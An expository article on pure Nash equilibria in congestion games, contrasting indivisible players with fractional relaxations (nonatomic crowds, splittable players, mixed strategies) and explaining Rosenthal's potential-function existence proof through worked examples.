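# Pure Nash equilibrium in congestion games: indivisible players and fractional relaxations

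## Players, resources and what counts as stable

In game theory, a congestion game models players who share resources such as roads, network links or freight routes. Each player chooses which resources to use, and her cost depends on how many others use each one. The American economist Robert Rosenthal introduced this class of games in 1973.

A basic question about any such game is whether it has a stable distribution of players over resources, meaning one in which no player has a reason to move. If players could be divided among resources in any proportions, the answer would usually be yes. When players cannot be divided, as with a driver who takes one road or a family that lives in one house, a stable distribution may not exist. Whether one does depends on how the costs work.

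### The model

*Congestion Games* (Roth, 2025), a set of lecture slides, defines a congestion game as having $n$ players and a finite set of resources. Each player has a list of strategies, each of which is a set of resources. Each resource $e$ has a cost function $c_e$, where $c_e(k)$ is the cost of using $e$ when $k$ players use it.

Once every player has picked a strategy, the result is an allocation $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. The load on a resource, $n_e(s)$, is the number of players whose strategy includes it. Player $i$ pays the sum of the costs of the resources she uses:

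$$\text{cost}_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} c_e(n_e(s)).$$

If a driver's route crosses a bridge and then follows the ring road, the driver's total delay is the delay on the bridge plus the delay on the ring road. The delay on the bridge depends on everyone who crosses it, wherever they are going. If every strategy consists of one resource, the game is a singleton game. All the examples below are singleton games.

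The definition is restrictive because all users of a resource face the same cost function and, according to the slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Congestion Games* lecture, the cost depends on how many players use the resource, not on who they are. Costs normally rise with the load, but the definition also allows them to fall, as when a bar becomes more enjoyable once other people arrive. These restrictions greatly reduce the number of values needed to describe the game. Roth points out that in a general game with $n$ players and $k$ actions each, it takes $k^n$ numbers to write down a single player's payoffs. For thirty drivers and two roads, that is over a billion numbers per driver. The congestion game needs sixty in total, one for each road at each load from 1 to 30.

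An allocation is a pure Nash equilibrium, or a stable allocation, if no single player can lower her own cost by switching while the others stay put. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every strategy $t_i$ open to her,

$$\text{cost}_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \le \text{cost}_i(t_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the choices of everyone else. The inequality is weak, so a player who would pay exactly the same elsewhere has no reason to leave. And a player who considers a move has to count herself at her destination. If $k$ players now use the other road, she would pay $c(k+1)$ there, not $c(k)$.

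### Three drivers, two roads

Suppose three drivers each choose between two identical roads, upper and lower, and each driver's cost is the number of drivers on her road. There are eight possible allocations. In two of them, all three drivers share one road and each has a cost of 3. Any of them could reduce her cost to 1 by moving to the empty road, so these allocations are not stable. In the other six, two drivers share a road and the third drives alone. The lone driver's cost would rise from 1 to 3 if she moved, while either of the other two would still have a cost of 2 if she moved. No driver can lower her cost by switching roads on her own, so all six allocations are pure Nash equilibria.

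An even division of three drivers would put 1.5 on each road, which is impossible with whole drivers, so two take one road and one takes the other. The fuller road has twice the cost of the emptier one, but nobody moves, because a driver who switched to the emptier road would raise its cost to what they already face. This split is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium, even though the drivers are indivisible.

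### Three meanings of "fractional"

The even split of 1.5 and 1.5 can arise in at least three ways, and the literature uses similar language for all of them.

One way is to replace the three drivers with a continuum of traffic of total size 3, in which each driver is too small to affect any cost. Such a game and its players are called nonatomic, while a player with a noticeable effect on costs is called atomic. Wardrop proposed the continuum model for road traffic in 1952. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) states its equilibrium condition in the now usual form, that every strategy in use costs no more than any alternative open to the same players. Because a driver doesn't affect the cost of the road she joins, she compares the current costs of the two roads. With loads of 2 and 1, everyone on the fuller road would want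 to leave. The only stable split is 1.5 on each road, which gives every driver a cost of 1.5.

Another way is to keep three large players and let each divide her weight. Three haulage firms, say, have one truckload of freight each and may send any part of it by either road. These are splittable players. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, gives the cost of such a player as her own load on each resource times the cost of that resource, summed over the resources. If firm $i$ sends $x_i$ by the upper road, where the total load is $L$, it pays

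$$x_i L + (1 - x_i)(3 - L).$$

If firm $i$ sends slightly more freight on the upper road, its total delay rises at the rate $L + x_i$, where $L$ is the delay to the added freight and $x_i$ is the extra delay to the freight it already sends there. The rate for the lower road is $(3 - L) + (1 - x_i)$. In equilibrium the two rates must be equal. Summing this equation over the three firms gives $4L = 4(3 - L)$, so $L = 1.5$ and each firm sends half its freight on each road.

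The continuum and the splitting firms agree here only because the roads are identical. Suppose the lower road is so wide that it always costs 3. In the continuum, all the traffic takes the upper road, since a tiny driver on the lower road would switch as long as the upper one cost less than 3. A splitting firm also considers how its freight slows the rest of its own freight, so it balances the two roads when $L + x_i = 3$. This gives $x_i = 0.75$ for each firm and a load of only 2.25 on the upper road. A theorem about one kind of fractional player therefore may not hold for the other.

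The remaining way is to keep the drivers indivisible and let them randomise. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over a player's strategies, and a mixed equilibrium is a choice of mixed strategies from which no player can lower her expected cost by changing her own. Suppose each of the three drivers chooses her road by tossing a fair coin. Whichever road a driver picks, on average one of the other two is also on it, so her expected cost is 2 on either road and she can't lower it by changing her probabilities. The expected load on each road is 1.5, but a driver's expected cost is 2 because she always adds her full weight to the load on the road she takes.

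| Version of the game | What "one half" measures | Loads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drivers, no randomising | nothing | 2 and 1 | 2, 2 and 1 |
| Continuum of drivers | share of the crowd on a road | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 for everyone |
| Three firms that split | share of a firm's freight | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 for each firm |
| Whole drivers who toss coins | probability of taking a road | 1.5 and 1.5 on average | 2 on average |

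The same pair of numbers, one half and one half, can describe a lottery over two actions, a crowd of small players divided between them, or one player's split load, so the three are easily confused. Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, replaces each player with many scaled-down copies and calls the shares of copies choosing each action a "mixed strategy", but warns that this is not a lottery. Splitting is not a lottery either. *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria of Large Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Players* (2018) links the term "splittable" to having infinitely many pure actions, whereas an unsplittable player has finitely many. Sending exactly half the freight by each road is one of a splittable firm's pure actions, and the three firms' equilibrium is pure.

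In very large populations the distinction between shares and lotteries fades. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) proves that a continuum of players who randomise independently has the same equilibria as one without randomising. The proof depends on no player having positive weight, because a finite number of players who randomise can all happen to choose the same road. Pure and mixed equilibria of finite games approach the continuum limit at different speeds. Cominetti and colleagues take two identical roads and $n$ drivers who each have weight $d/n$, so that total traffic stays at $d$. In a pure equilibrium the loads on the roads differ by at most one driver, or $d/n$. If every driver chooses by tossing a coin, the load on a road has a standard deviation of $d/(2\sqrt{n})$, which shrinks far more slowly. Both quantities go to zero, so both kinds of equilibrium converge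 to the even split of the continuum.

### Why a mixed equilibrium is not enough

Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof uses a continuous map that shifts each player's probabilities towards strategies that would do better than her current mix. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures that the map leaves some profile unchanged, and at that profile no player has a better strategy to shift towards. The argument needs probabilities that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. There are no small steps between the eight allocations of three whole drivers, so the proof does not give a pure equilibrium.

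An equilibrium in randomised strategies always exists, but the allocation it produces may not be stable. Randomising suits poker, where a player who always opened on a high card would reveal her hand. In the three-person poker game that Nash worked out, the first player opens on a high card with probability 0.308. When the three drivers toss coins to choose their roads, none of them can expect to do better by choosing differently. Yet with probability one quarter all three end up on the same road, where each has a delay of 3 and could reduce it to 1 by moving. The outcome itself has to be stable when people are choosing something like a house or a shipping berth, which they keep after seeing where everyone else went.

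One reply is that the probabilities can be read as long-run frequencies. The three drivers collide on a quarter of mornings, and over the year nobody can do better on average. This seems a fair reading for daily traffic, but it still describes a pattern of behaviour over many mornings, not an allocation in which the drivers settle.

### The chase

In the three-driver game the coins at least land on a stable allocation three times out of four. There are games in which they never do, because there is nothing stable to land on. The smallest has two players, each with two strategies. (A player with only one strategy has nothing to decide, and if only one player has a real choice she can take her cheapest option and stop.)

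A pursuer and an evader each choose between the same two roads. The pursuer's cost is 0 if they share a road and 1 otherwise, while the evader's cost is 1 if they share a road and 0 otherwise. If both start on the upper road, the evader moves to the lower road, the pursuer follows, the evader moves back up, and the pursuer follows again, which returns them to where they began. These moves pass through all four possible allocations, and in each one a player can lower their cost by switching roads, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

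This game has the same structure as matching pennies, which Roth uses as an example of a game where players who keep improving their position never stop moving. Endless movement does not by itself prove that a game has no pure equilibrium. The University of Edinburgh slides give a game where the same chase occupies one corner of a larger table. Players who start in that corner and always choose their best reply circle in it forever, even though another cell is a pure equilibrium that both would prefer. The chase on its own has no pure equilibrium because its cycle passes through every allocation.

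The chase has no stable allocation when each player must commit to one road, but it has one when the players are fractional. In the fractional version, a unit mass of tiny pursuers replaces the pursuer, and a unit mass of tiny evaders replaces the evader. Each pursuer's cost is the fraction of evaders on the other road, and each evader's cost is the fraction of pursuers on her own. If both groups divide evenly, everyone's cost is one half on either road, so nobody has a reason to move. The even division is also stable for two large players who may split between the roads, and it is the mixed equilibrium of the original chase.

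Relaxing whole players to fractional ones loses nothing in the three-driver game, but in the chase it hides the lack of a pure equilibrium. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) reports that more than a third of randomly chosen games have no pure equilibrium in the limit as the games grow large. Rosenthal proved, however, that every congestion game has one.

The chase falls outside his theorem because its players disagree about what a crowded road costs. Even when players disagree in this way, a pure equilibrium exists in the crowding games that Milchtaich studies, where each player chooses a single action, as long as crowding is bad for everyone and all players have the same weight. The pursuer violates the first condition because she prefers to share a road. Unequal weights can also rule out a pure equilibrium, which Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) describe as well known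 in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*. Costs that depend on the mix of player types at a resource can recreate the chase in a less obvious form.

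## Why fractional allocations have an equilibrium

Each fractional example so far had an equilibrium where the relevant costs were equal. Several proofs guarantee an equilibrium in other fractional games too, but they start from different premises, and only some of those premises hold when players are indivisible. Whether we can infer anything about indivisible players from a fractional equilibrium therefore depends on which proof we use to show that it exists.

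### One function to minimise

With a continuum of drivers, some allocation always meets Wardrop's condition that no route in use takes longer than an available alternative. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, credit the proof to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955, published as a book in 1956). Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, note that large trucking firms near their terminals and the armed forces are exceptions that would need a different model.

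The proof uses a single function of the loads. If resource $e$ carries load $x_e$ and costs $c_e(x_e)$, the function is

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_e \int_0^{x_e} c_e(u)\,du.$$

We can picture $\Phi$ by adding traffic to each road drop by drop and recording each drop's delay at the moment it arrives. $\Phi$ is the sum of these recorded delays. On a road whose delay rises with its load, this sum is less than the total delay, because the early drops also end up with the final, higher delay.

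Take a continuum of traffic of total size 3 and two roads. The upper road costs its load, $x$, and the lower road costs 1 plus its load, or $4 - x$. Then

$$\Phi = \frac{x^2}{2} + (3 - x) + \frac{(3-x)^2}{2},$$

and its derivative is $x - (4 - x)$, which is the cost of the upper road minus the cost of the lower one. So $\Phi$ falls as traffic shifts to the cheaper road, and it stops falling when the costs are equal. That happens at $x = 2$, where both roads cost 2. A planner who wanted the lowest total delay would choose $x = 1.75$ instead, so the drivers are not minimising anything they would recognise as a common goal.

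The general proof has the same shape. The possible allocations form a closed and bounded set, and $\Phi$ is continuous on it, so $\Phi$ has a minimum somewhere. At that minimum, suppose some traffic uses strategy $r$, and its members could use strategy $q$ instead. Move a small amount $\delta$ of traffic from $r$ to $q$. Resources that belong to both strategies keep their loads. On the others, the derivative of each integral is the cost itself, so $\Phi$ changes by

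$$\delta\Big(\sum_{e \in q} c_e(x_e) - \sum_{e \in r} c_e(x_e)\Big)$$

plus an error that shrinks faster than $\delta$. If $q$ were cheaper than $r$, a small enough $\delta$ would lower $\Phi$ below its minimum, which is impossible. Hence no strategy in use costs more than any alternative open to the same traffic, which is Wardrop's condition.

Correa and Stier-Moses note that minimisers of $\Phi$ are equilibria even when some costs fall as the load grows, although there may then be several equilibria with different loads. If no cost falls as its load grows, the converse also holds. $\Phi$ is then convex, meaning that its graph never lies above the straight line between two of its points, so every local minimum is global and the Wardrop equilibria are exactly the minimisers of $\Phi$. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (2015) uses this result to prove existence, and *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg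 Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) restates it for the case where $\Phi$ has a single minimiser. If costs rise strictly, every equilibrium has the same loads, though the drivers who make up each load may differ.

*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) identifies the common cost as the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that all traffic must travel. This multiplier is the rate at which the minimum of $\Phi$ rises as traffic increases. In the example above, the minimum of $\Phi$ is 3.5, and adding a little more traffic would raise it at a rate of 2, the cost every driver already faces.

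The proof fails for whole drivers because it relies on moving a small amount $\delta$ of load. A whole driver can't move in part, and when she moves, she changes the cost of the road she joins. $\Phi$ still has a minimum over the whole-number allocations, but that minimum may not be an equilibrium. Suppose a single driver of weight 1 chooses between a road that costs $2u^3$ at load $u$ and a road that always costs 1. The integral up to load 1 is one half on the first road and 1 on the second, so $\Phi$ is smaller when she takes the first road. But her cost there is 2, and it would be 1 on the second road. The integral is too low because it includes the costs at loads below 1, while a whole driver faces only the cost at load 1. Rosenthal fixes this by replacing the integral with a sum over whole players.

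### When no single function fits

Beckmann's function exists because all drivers on a road face the same cost and add to it equally. Correa and Stier-Moses give a test for whether a function of this kind exists when a road's cost also depends on traffic elsewhere, as when oncoming traffic slows a narrow street. An extra unit of traffic on $a$ must change the cost of $b$ by the same amount as an extra unit on $b$ changes the cost of $a$. The chase fails this test because the two effects have opposite signs. More evaders on the upper road attract pursuers to it, while more pursuers there drive the evaders away.

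*Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) proves that an equilibrium exists in games with a continuum of players and finitely many actions. The main condition is that each player's payoff varies continuously with what the population does. A technical condition also ensures that the set of players who prefer one action to another has a well-defined size. Players can have different preferences, and the game does not need a potential function.

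For simplicity, suppose there are finitely many types of player. A best reply to an allocation divides each type, in any proportions, among the actions that have the lowest cost for it under that allocation. Any mixture of two best replies is therefore also a best reply, so the set of best replies is convex. Because costs are continuous, a limit of best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees an allocation that is a best reply to itself, which is an equilibrium.

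In the fractional chase, let $p$ be the share of pursuers on the upper road and $e$ the share of evaders there. The pursuers' best reply is $p = 0$ when $e$ is below one half and $p = 1$ when $e$ is above it. When $e$ is exactly one half, every $p$ from 0 to 1 is a best reply, so the graph of best replies against $e$ is a step with a vertical segment at one half. The evaders' best reply is a step in the other direction, and the two steps cross at the equilibrium, where both groups divide evenly between the roads. With one indivisible pursuer and one indivisible evader, both steps lose the points between 0 and 1, so the graphs no longer intersect and there is no pure equilibrium.

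Schmeidler first proved that an equilibrium exists when players may randomise. To obtain one in pure strategies, he added the restriction that a player's payoff depends only on her own action and on how much of the population takes each action. If everyone in a crowd would toss a fair coin to choose between two routes, half the crowd can instead take one route and half the other, and every load stays the same. Aumann's result on integrals of sets makes this exact for a continuum of players. The pure-strategy result also requires tight limits on the number of available actions. *On the existence of pure strategy equilibria in games* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 1997) shows by counterexample that these limits can't be relaxed.

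*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) applies Schmeidler's theorem to travellers who value destinations differently. In one example, a population of size 9 chooses between two destinations, and the travellers' values for the two are spread evenly over a square with sides from 0 to 3. At load $x$, the delay is $33 + 6x$ at the first destination and $4x$ at the second. In equilibrium, half a unit of traffic goes to the first destination, where the delay is 36, and the other 8.5 units go to the second, where it is 34. Nobody wants to switch, because the travellers at the first destination are those who value it at least 2 more than the second. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium even when a traveller's payoff is not simply value minus delay, provided that it is a continuous function of the two.

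An equilibrium can also be shown to exist without a potential or a fixed-point theorem. In *A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games*, Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz (2016) construct one for a nonatomic singleton game. In the simplest version, each resource is a container, and each type of player is a coloured liquid that can flow between the containers its members may use. Pistons descend on all the containers at the same time. When some pistons stop, the liquid beneath them can't flow to any container whose piston is still moving. Pistons that stop later stop at lower levels, and a lower level means a lower cost, so no player can switch to a lower-cost resource and the final levels are an equilibrium. Unlike Schmeidler's proof, the construction gives an explicit formula for the equilibrium costs. It depends on the liquid being divisible in any proportion.

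### Players who split

Neither argument covers the haulage firms that divide their freight, because both assume players too small to affect costs. The relevant theorem is in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965). In terms of costs, an equilibrium exists if each player chooses from a convex, closed and bounded set, and her cost is continuous in everybody's choices and convex in her own choice when the others' are fixed. Rosen also allows one player's options to depend on what the others choose.

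Harks and Timmermans (2018), in *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, show how splittable players fit these conditions. A player with weight $d_i$ chooses non-negative amounts that add up to $d_i$, and the average of two such divisions is another one, so her options form a convex set. Convexity of her cost takes more work. If the others put load $y$ on a resource and she adds $z$, she pays $z\,c(y+z)$ there, and the second derivative of this in $z$ is

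$$2c'(y+z) + z\,c''(y+z).$$

The expression can't be negative if $c$ is increasing and convex. Her best replies then form a convex set, so an equilibrium exists by Kakutani's theorem, as before.

According to *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018), rising costs are enough to characterise the equilibrium of a continuum of drivers by a first-order condition, but with large players the costs must also be convex. The difference comes from the optimisation problems, as formulated in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023). For a continuum, each group's flow solves a linear programme in which the road costs are fixed numbers, whereas a splittable player solves a convex programme in which the road costs change with her own flow. In both cases the separate problems must be solved together, and there need not be a single function whose minimum solves them all.

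The existence argument can fail without the convexity premise. Suppose two firms each send freight of weight 1 over two identical roads, an upper and a lower, whose cost per unit of freight equals the load up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If one firm splits its freight equally, the other has a total cost of 1 if it does the same, but only $15/16$ if it sends a quarter by one road and three quarters by the other. Its best replies are therefore to send either one quarter or three quarters by the upper road. This set is not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply. The game still has an equilibrium, in which both firms send a third of their freight by the upper road, so Rosen's conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary.

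His theorem includes Nash's as a special case. A player's expected cost is linear in her own probabilities, and therefore convex, and the lotteries over a finite list of actions form a convex set. Without lotteries or splitting, a driver with two roads has only two options, "up" and "down", with no midpoint between them. Her options then do not form a convex set, whatever the cost functions are.

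### Minima and saddle points

Beckmann's argument minimizes a function, while the fixed-point arguments show that there is an allocation where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both work on a continuous set under mild conditions. When only whole-number allocations are allowed, the function still has a minimum, but a fixed point may not exist.

The chase gives a function on which to compare them. With $p$ and $e$ as before, now for one pursuer and one evader who may each split, let

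$$F(p, e) = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

This is the pursuer's cost, the extent to which the two players are on different roads. The pursuer chooses $p$ to minimise $F$, and the evader chooses $e$ to maximise it. An equilibrium is a saddle point of $F$, where no change in $p$ alone lowers $F$ and no change in $e$ alone raises it. The centre of the unit square, $p = e = \tfrac12$, is a saddle point because $F$ equals $\tfrac12$ there and stays the same if only one variable changes. If the players are indivisible, $p$ and $e$ can each only be 0 or 1, so only the corners of the square are allowed.

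| | Evader on lower road ($e=0$) | Evader on upper road ($e=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer on lower road ($p=0$) | 0 | 1 |
| Pursuer on upper road ($p=1$) | 1 | 0 |

None of the four corners is a saddle point, because at each of them one player gains by switching, as in the original chase.

The same failure appears when one player must commit first. On the corners, $F$ is 1 if the pursuer commits first and 0 if the evader does. When splitting is allowed, the pursuer can choose $p = \tfrac12$ and hold $F$ to one half whatever the evader does, and the evader can likewise keep it from falling below one half. By the minimax theorem, both orders of commitment give the same value when players may randomise. Nash observed in *Equilibrium points in n-person games* that his existence theorem is equivalent to the minimax theorem for two players with opposed interests. Neither theorem removes the gap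 between 0 and 1 at the corners.

Now suppose $F$ stays the same but one player's aim changes, so that the two are friends who want to meet and both want $F$ to be small. Its minimum over the four corners is 0, which they reach when both take the upper road or both take the lower one, and neither then wants to move. A finite list of numbers always has a smallest member, so a function still has a minimum after the fractional allocations are removed. It may no longer have a saddle point, because the saddle point may have been at a fractional allocation.

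That is why a proof by minimisation can carry over to whole players, though the minimum also has to be an equilibrium. The driver facing the $2u^3$ road was at a minimum of $\Phi$ and still wanted to leave, because $\Phi$ did not measure the cost to her of moving as a whole player. For whole players, the function must fall whenever a player lowers her own cost by moving. If such a function exists, its minimum over the finite set of allocations is an equilibrium. If the only proof of a fractional equilibrium is a fixed-point argument, as in a contest between two types where one gains what the other loses, the proof gives no reason to expect an equilibrium for whole players, though one may exist.

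### A road that closes when it is full

Continuity is a harmless premise when delays are smooth, but a hard capacity violates it. Su and colleagues describe a single road with a cost equal to its load and a capacity of one half. The travellers who want to use it have total size 1, and each values the trip at between 2 and 3 and staying at home at 0. If the load exceeds the capacity, everyone on the road suffers an unlimited loss.

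This game has no equilibrium, even though its players form a continuum. If the load is at most one half, travellers at home gain by setting out, because a single traveller has no size and can't push the load over the limit. If the load is above one half, everyone on the road would rather be at home. Randomising doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in general either, because the jump in payoffs violates the condition that Schmeidler's theorem requires.

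Beckmann's function $\Phi$ still has a minimum under the capacity limit, but that minimum may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the alternative to the limited road is a second road that always costs 1, rather than staying at home. Minimising $\Phi$ subject to the limit then puts half the traffic on each road. The limited road costs one half and the other costs 1, so Wardrop's condition fails. The proof would move a small positive amount $\delta$ of traffic to the cheaper road, but the capacity forbids this. A single traveller can still switch because they have size zero.

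How serious this is depends on the definition of equilibrium. Su and colleagues point out that if only groups of positive size may deviate, the half-and-half allocation is an equilibrium, since any such group would overfill the limited road. Another repair is to add a queueing delay to the limited road. A delay of one half would make both roads cost 1. Modellers do interpret the multiplier on a capacity limit as queueing delay, according to Correa and Stier-Moses, who call the approach controversial.

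In this example, indivisible players have an equilibrium but a continuum of players does not. Suppose two indivisible drivers, each of weight one half, share the same two roads. If one takes the limited road, the second driver can't join her without bringing its load to 1, so the second driver stays on the road that costs 1 and the allocation is stable. This equilibrium exists because a driver's own weight changes the load on the road she moves to, an effect that is negligible for each member of a continuum.

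### A crowd whose members congest unequally

The remaining premise is that a potential exists. In *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026) study electric cars that choose between charging stations and need different amounts of energy. They prove that in their setting a potential generally does not exist when players contribute unequally to congestion. The symmetry test shows why. If one car needs twice as much energy as another and slows it twice as much as it is slowed in return, no single function can have both effects as its derivatives.

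In that simple case, doubling the large car's costs restores the symmetry. Doubling all of a player's costs doesn't change which station she prefers, so we can still find the equilibrium using a function of the rescaled costs. Dupont and colleagues show that rescaling works whenever congestion depends on one weighted total. It generally fails when congestion depends on two or more, such as the number of cars and the energy they draw. Congestion may depend mostly on the number of cars at one station and mostly on energy at another, in which case the factor that restores symmetry at the first is wrong for the second.

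Their proof of existence adds noise. Each player receives a random shock to her cost at every station and then picks the cheapest. For a player with characteristics $x$, let $c_i(x)$ be her personal cost of station $i$ and $h_i$ the congestion cost there. With shocks from a Gumbel distribution and a noise level $\sigma$, the share of such players who choose station $i$ is

$$a_i(x) = \frac{e^{-(c_i(x) + h_i)/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{-(c_j(x) + h_j)/\sigma}}.$$

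Because $h_i$ depends on who chooses station $i$, an equilibrium is an allocation that this formula maps to itself. The noise replaces abrupt best replies with shares that change smoothly, and the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem, a fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces, guarantees an equilibrium for every positive $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the share at a player's lowest-cost station tends to 1, and in the limit almost every player chooses a single station.

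The last step requires continuous congestion costs and an absence of ties. The second condition means that, for any two stations and any given amount, the players whose personal costs at the two stations differ by exactly that amount make up a negligible part of the population. A crowd of identical pursuers violates this condition, since all of them are indifferent at once when the evaders divide evenly. Schmeidler's theorem still gives that crowd a pure equilibrium, because half its members can take each road, whereas a single indivisible pursuer cannot split between the two.

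## Rosenthal's potential function and existence for identical players

Rosenthal's theorem of 1973 says that every congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium. He proved it with a potential, a function that falls whenever a player lowers her own cost by moving. For each resource, his potential adds up the cost at every load from 1 to the current load:

$$P(s) = \sum_e \big(c_e(1) + c_e(2) + \dots + c_e(n_e(s))\big).$$

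Suppose player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $t_i$. Resources that belong to both strategies keep their loads. On each resource she leaves, the sum loses its last term, $c_e(n_e(s))$, which is what she was paying there. On each resource she joins, the sum gains the term $c_e(n_e(s)+1)$, which is what she will pay there. Adding these changes gives

$$P(t_i, s_{-i}) - P(s) = \text{cost}_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - \text{cost}_i(s).$$

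There are finitely many allocations, so $P$ attains its minimum at one of them. No player can lower her own cost there, so that allocation is a pure Nash equilibrium. The equation also shows that $P$ falls with every improving move, so a sequence of improving moves never repeats an allocation. Every such sequence therefore ends (the finite improvement property), and it can end only at an equilibrium.

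Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, prove the theorem by putting the players in order. The players arrive one at a time, and each records her cost on arrival. The $k$-th player to reach resource $e$ records $c_e(k)$ for it, so the entries add up to $P$ whatever the order. Any player can therefore be treated as the last to arrive. The last player's entry is her actual cost, and if she moves, no other entry changes, so $P$ changes by the same amount as her cost.

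### Three travellers and a ferry

Ann, Ben and Cat can each go by road or by ferry. To go by road, Ann needs both the bridge and the ring road, Ben needs only the bridge, and Cat needs only the ring road. The bridge costs 3 for one user and 7 each for two. The ring road costs 2 for one user and 4 each for two. The ferry costs 12 to hire, split equally among its passengers, so each pays 12, 6 or 4. All three start on the ferry.

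| Move | Ann pays | Ben pays | Cat pays | Mover's cost | $P$ | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | | 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 | 12 |
| Cat takes the ring road | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 to 2 | 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 | 14 |
| Ben takes the bridge | 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 to 3 | 12 + 3 + 2 = 17 | 17 |
| Ann takes both roads | 11 | 7 | 4 | 12 to 11 | 3 + 7 + 2 + 4 = 16 | 22 |

At each step, $P$ falls by the mover's saving. In the last allocation, anyone who went back to the ferry would pay 12, so nobody moves. This allocation is the game's only pure equilibrium, and nobody pays less in it than at the start. The total paid rises from 12 to 22, while $P$ falls from 22 to 16. As Fabrikant and colleagues note, the potential has no intuitive meaning as social welfare.

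### Costs of any shape

Rosenthal's proof works even though the ferry's cost falls as more people use it. The proof uses only the cost at each whole-number load, and these costs can rise, fall or jump. It doesn't require continuity or convexity, which concern the loads between whole numbers, and these never occur. A hard capacity limit can leave a continuum of players without an equilibrium, but it causes no difficulty here. If a road has room for one driver, we can give it an enormous cost at a load of 2, and Rosenthal's theorem applies.

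The theorem still applies when a resource costs some players more than others, as long as the difference doesn't depend on the load. If Cat gets seasick and the ferry always costs her 3 more than it costs the others, we can add a resource with a cost of 3 that only her ferry strategy uses. The theorem does require every user of a resource to add the same amount to its load and, apart from such fixed differences, to face the same cost at each load.

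$P$ replaces Beckmann's integral with a sum. On a graph of a road's cost against its load, the integral is the area under the curve, and the sum is the area under a staircase whose steps are one player wide and as high as the curve at their right-hand edge. For the single driver who faced the $2u^3$ road, the sum on that road is 2, her actual cost, so minimising $P$ puts her on the other road, where her cost is 1. The difference between the sum and the integral disappears as players shrink. If $n$ players have weight $d/n$ each and costs rise with the load, the steps are $d/n$ wide and the area under the staircase exceeds the integral on each road by at most $(d/n)(c(d) - c(0))$.

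Christodoulou and colleagues also note that, for indivisible players, a pure equilibrium need only be a local minimum of $P$, not a global one as with Beckmann's function. Suppose two drivers choose between two lanes. Each lane costs 1 for a lone driver and 10 each for two, and the upper lane costs the first driver an extra 1. If the first driver takes the upper lane and the second takes the lower, $P$ is 3. If they swap, it is 2. Both allocations are equilibria, because a driver who moves alone has to share a lane. A crowd of tiny drivers in the first driver's position would leave the upper lane, since each would face a cost of only 1 on the lower one.

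Every equilibrium is a global minimum of $P$ in the simplest case, where strategies are single resources open to everyone and costs rise with the load. Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad (2011), in *A formula for Nash equilibria in monotone singleton congestion games*, find all the equilibria of such a game without using a potential. They list the cost of every resource at every load and take the $n$ smallest entries, starting from load 1 on each resource. The number of entries taken from a resource is its equilibrium load. For three drivers and two roads, each with a cost equal to its load, the entries are 1, 2 and 3 for each road. The three smallest are both 1s and either of the 2s, which gives loads of 2 and 1 or 1 and 2. The allocation is stable because every player's cost is one of the chosen entries, while a player who moved would face an entry that wasn't chosen and is therefore no smaller. The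 chosen entries add up to $P$, so no allocation has a lower potential.

### Exact and weaker potentials

When one player moves, Rosenthal's function changes by exactly as much as that player's cost, which is a stronger property than an existence proof requires. *Potential Games* (Monderer and Shapley, 1996) distinguishes four kinds of potential. In the table, $\Delta$ stands for the change when a single player $i$ moves.

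| Potential | Condition on every move |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\Delta P = \Delta\text{cost}_i$ |
| Weighted | $\Delta\text{cost}_i = w_i\,\Delta P$, where $w_i > 0$ is fixed for each player |
| Ordinal | $\Delta P < 0$ exactly when $\Delta\text{cost}_i < 0$ |
| Generalised ordinal | $\Delta P < 0$ whenever $\Delta\text{cost}_i < 0$ |

Each condition implies the next. Any of the four guarantees that a finite game has a pure equilibrium, by the same argument as for Rosenthal's potential.

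An exact potential becomes a weighted one if Ann counts her costs in minutes while everyone else counts in hours. Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate an ordinal potential with a game in which people choose between two parties. Each pair of people has a weight, positive for friends and negative for enemies. A person's balance is the sum of her weights with members of her own party minus the sum with members of the other. Her payoff is 1 if the balance is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative. When she switches parties, her payoff changes in the same direction as the total weight of all same-party pairs minus that of all different-party pairs, though the amounts can differ. For example, if her balance is −7, switching raises her payoff by 2 and this difference in total weights by 14. The difference with its sign reversed is therefore an ordinal potential.

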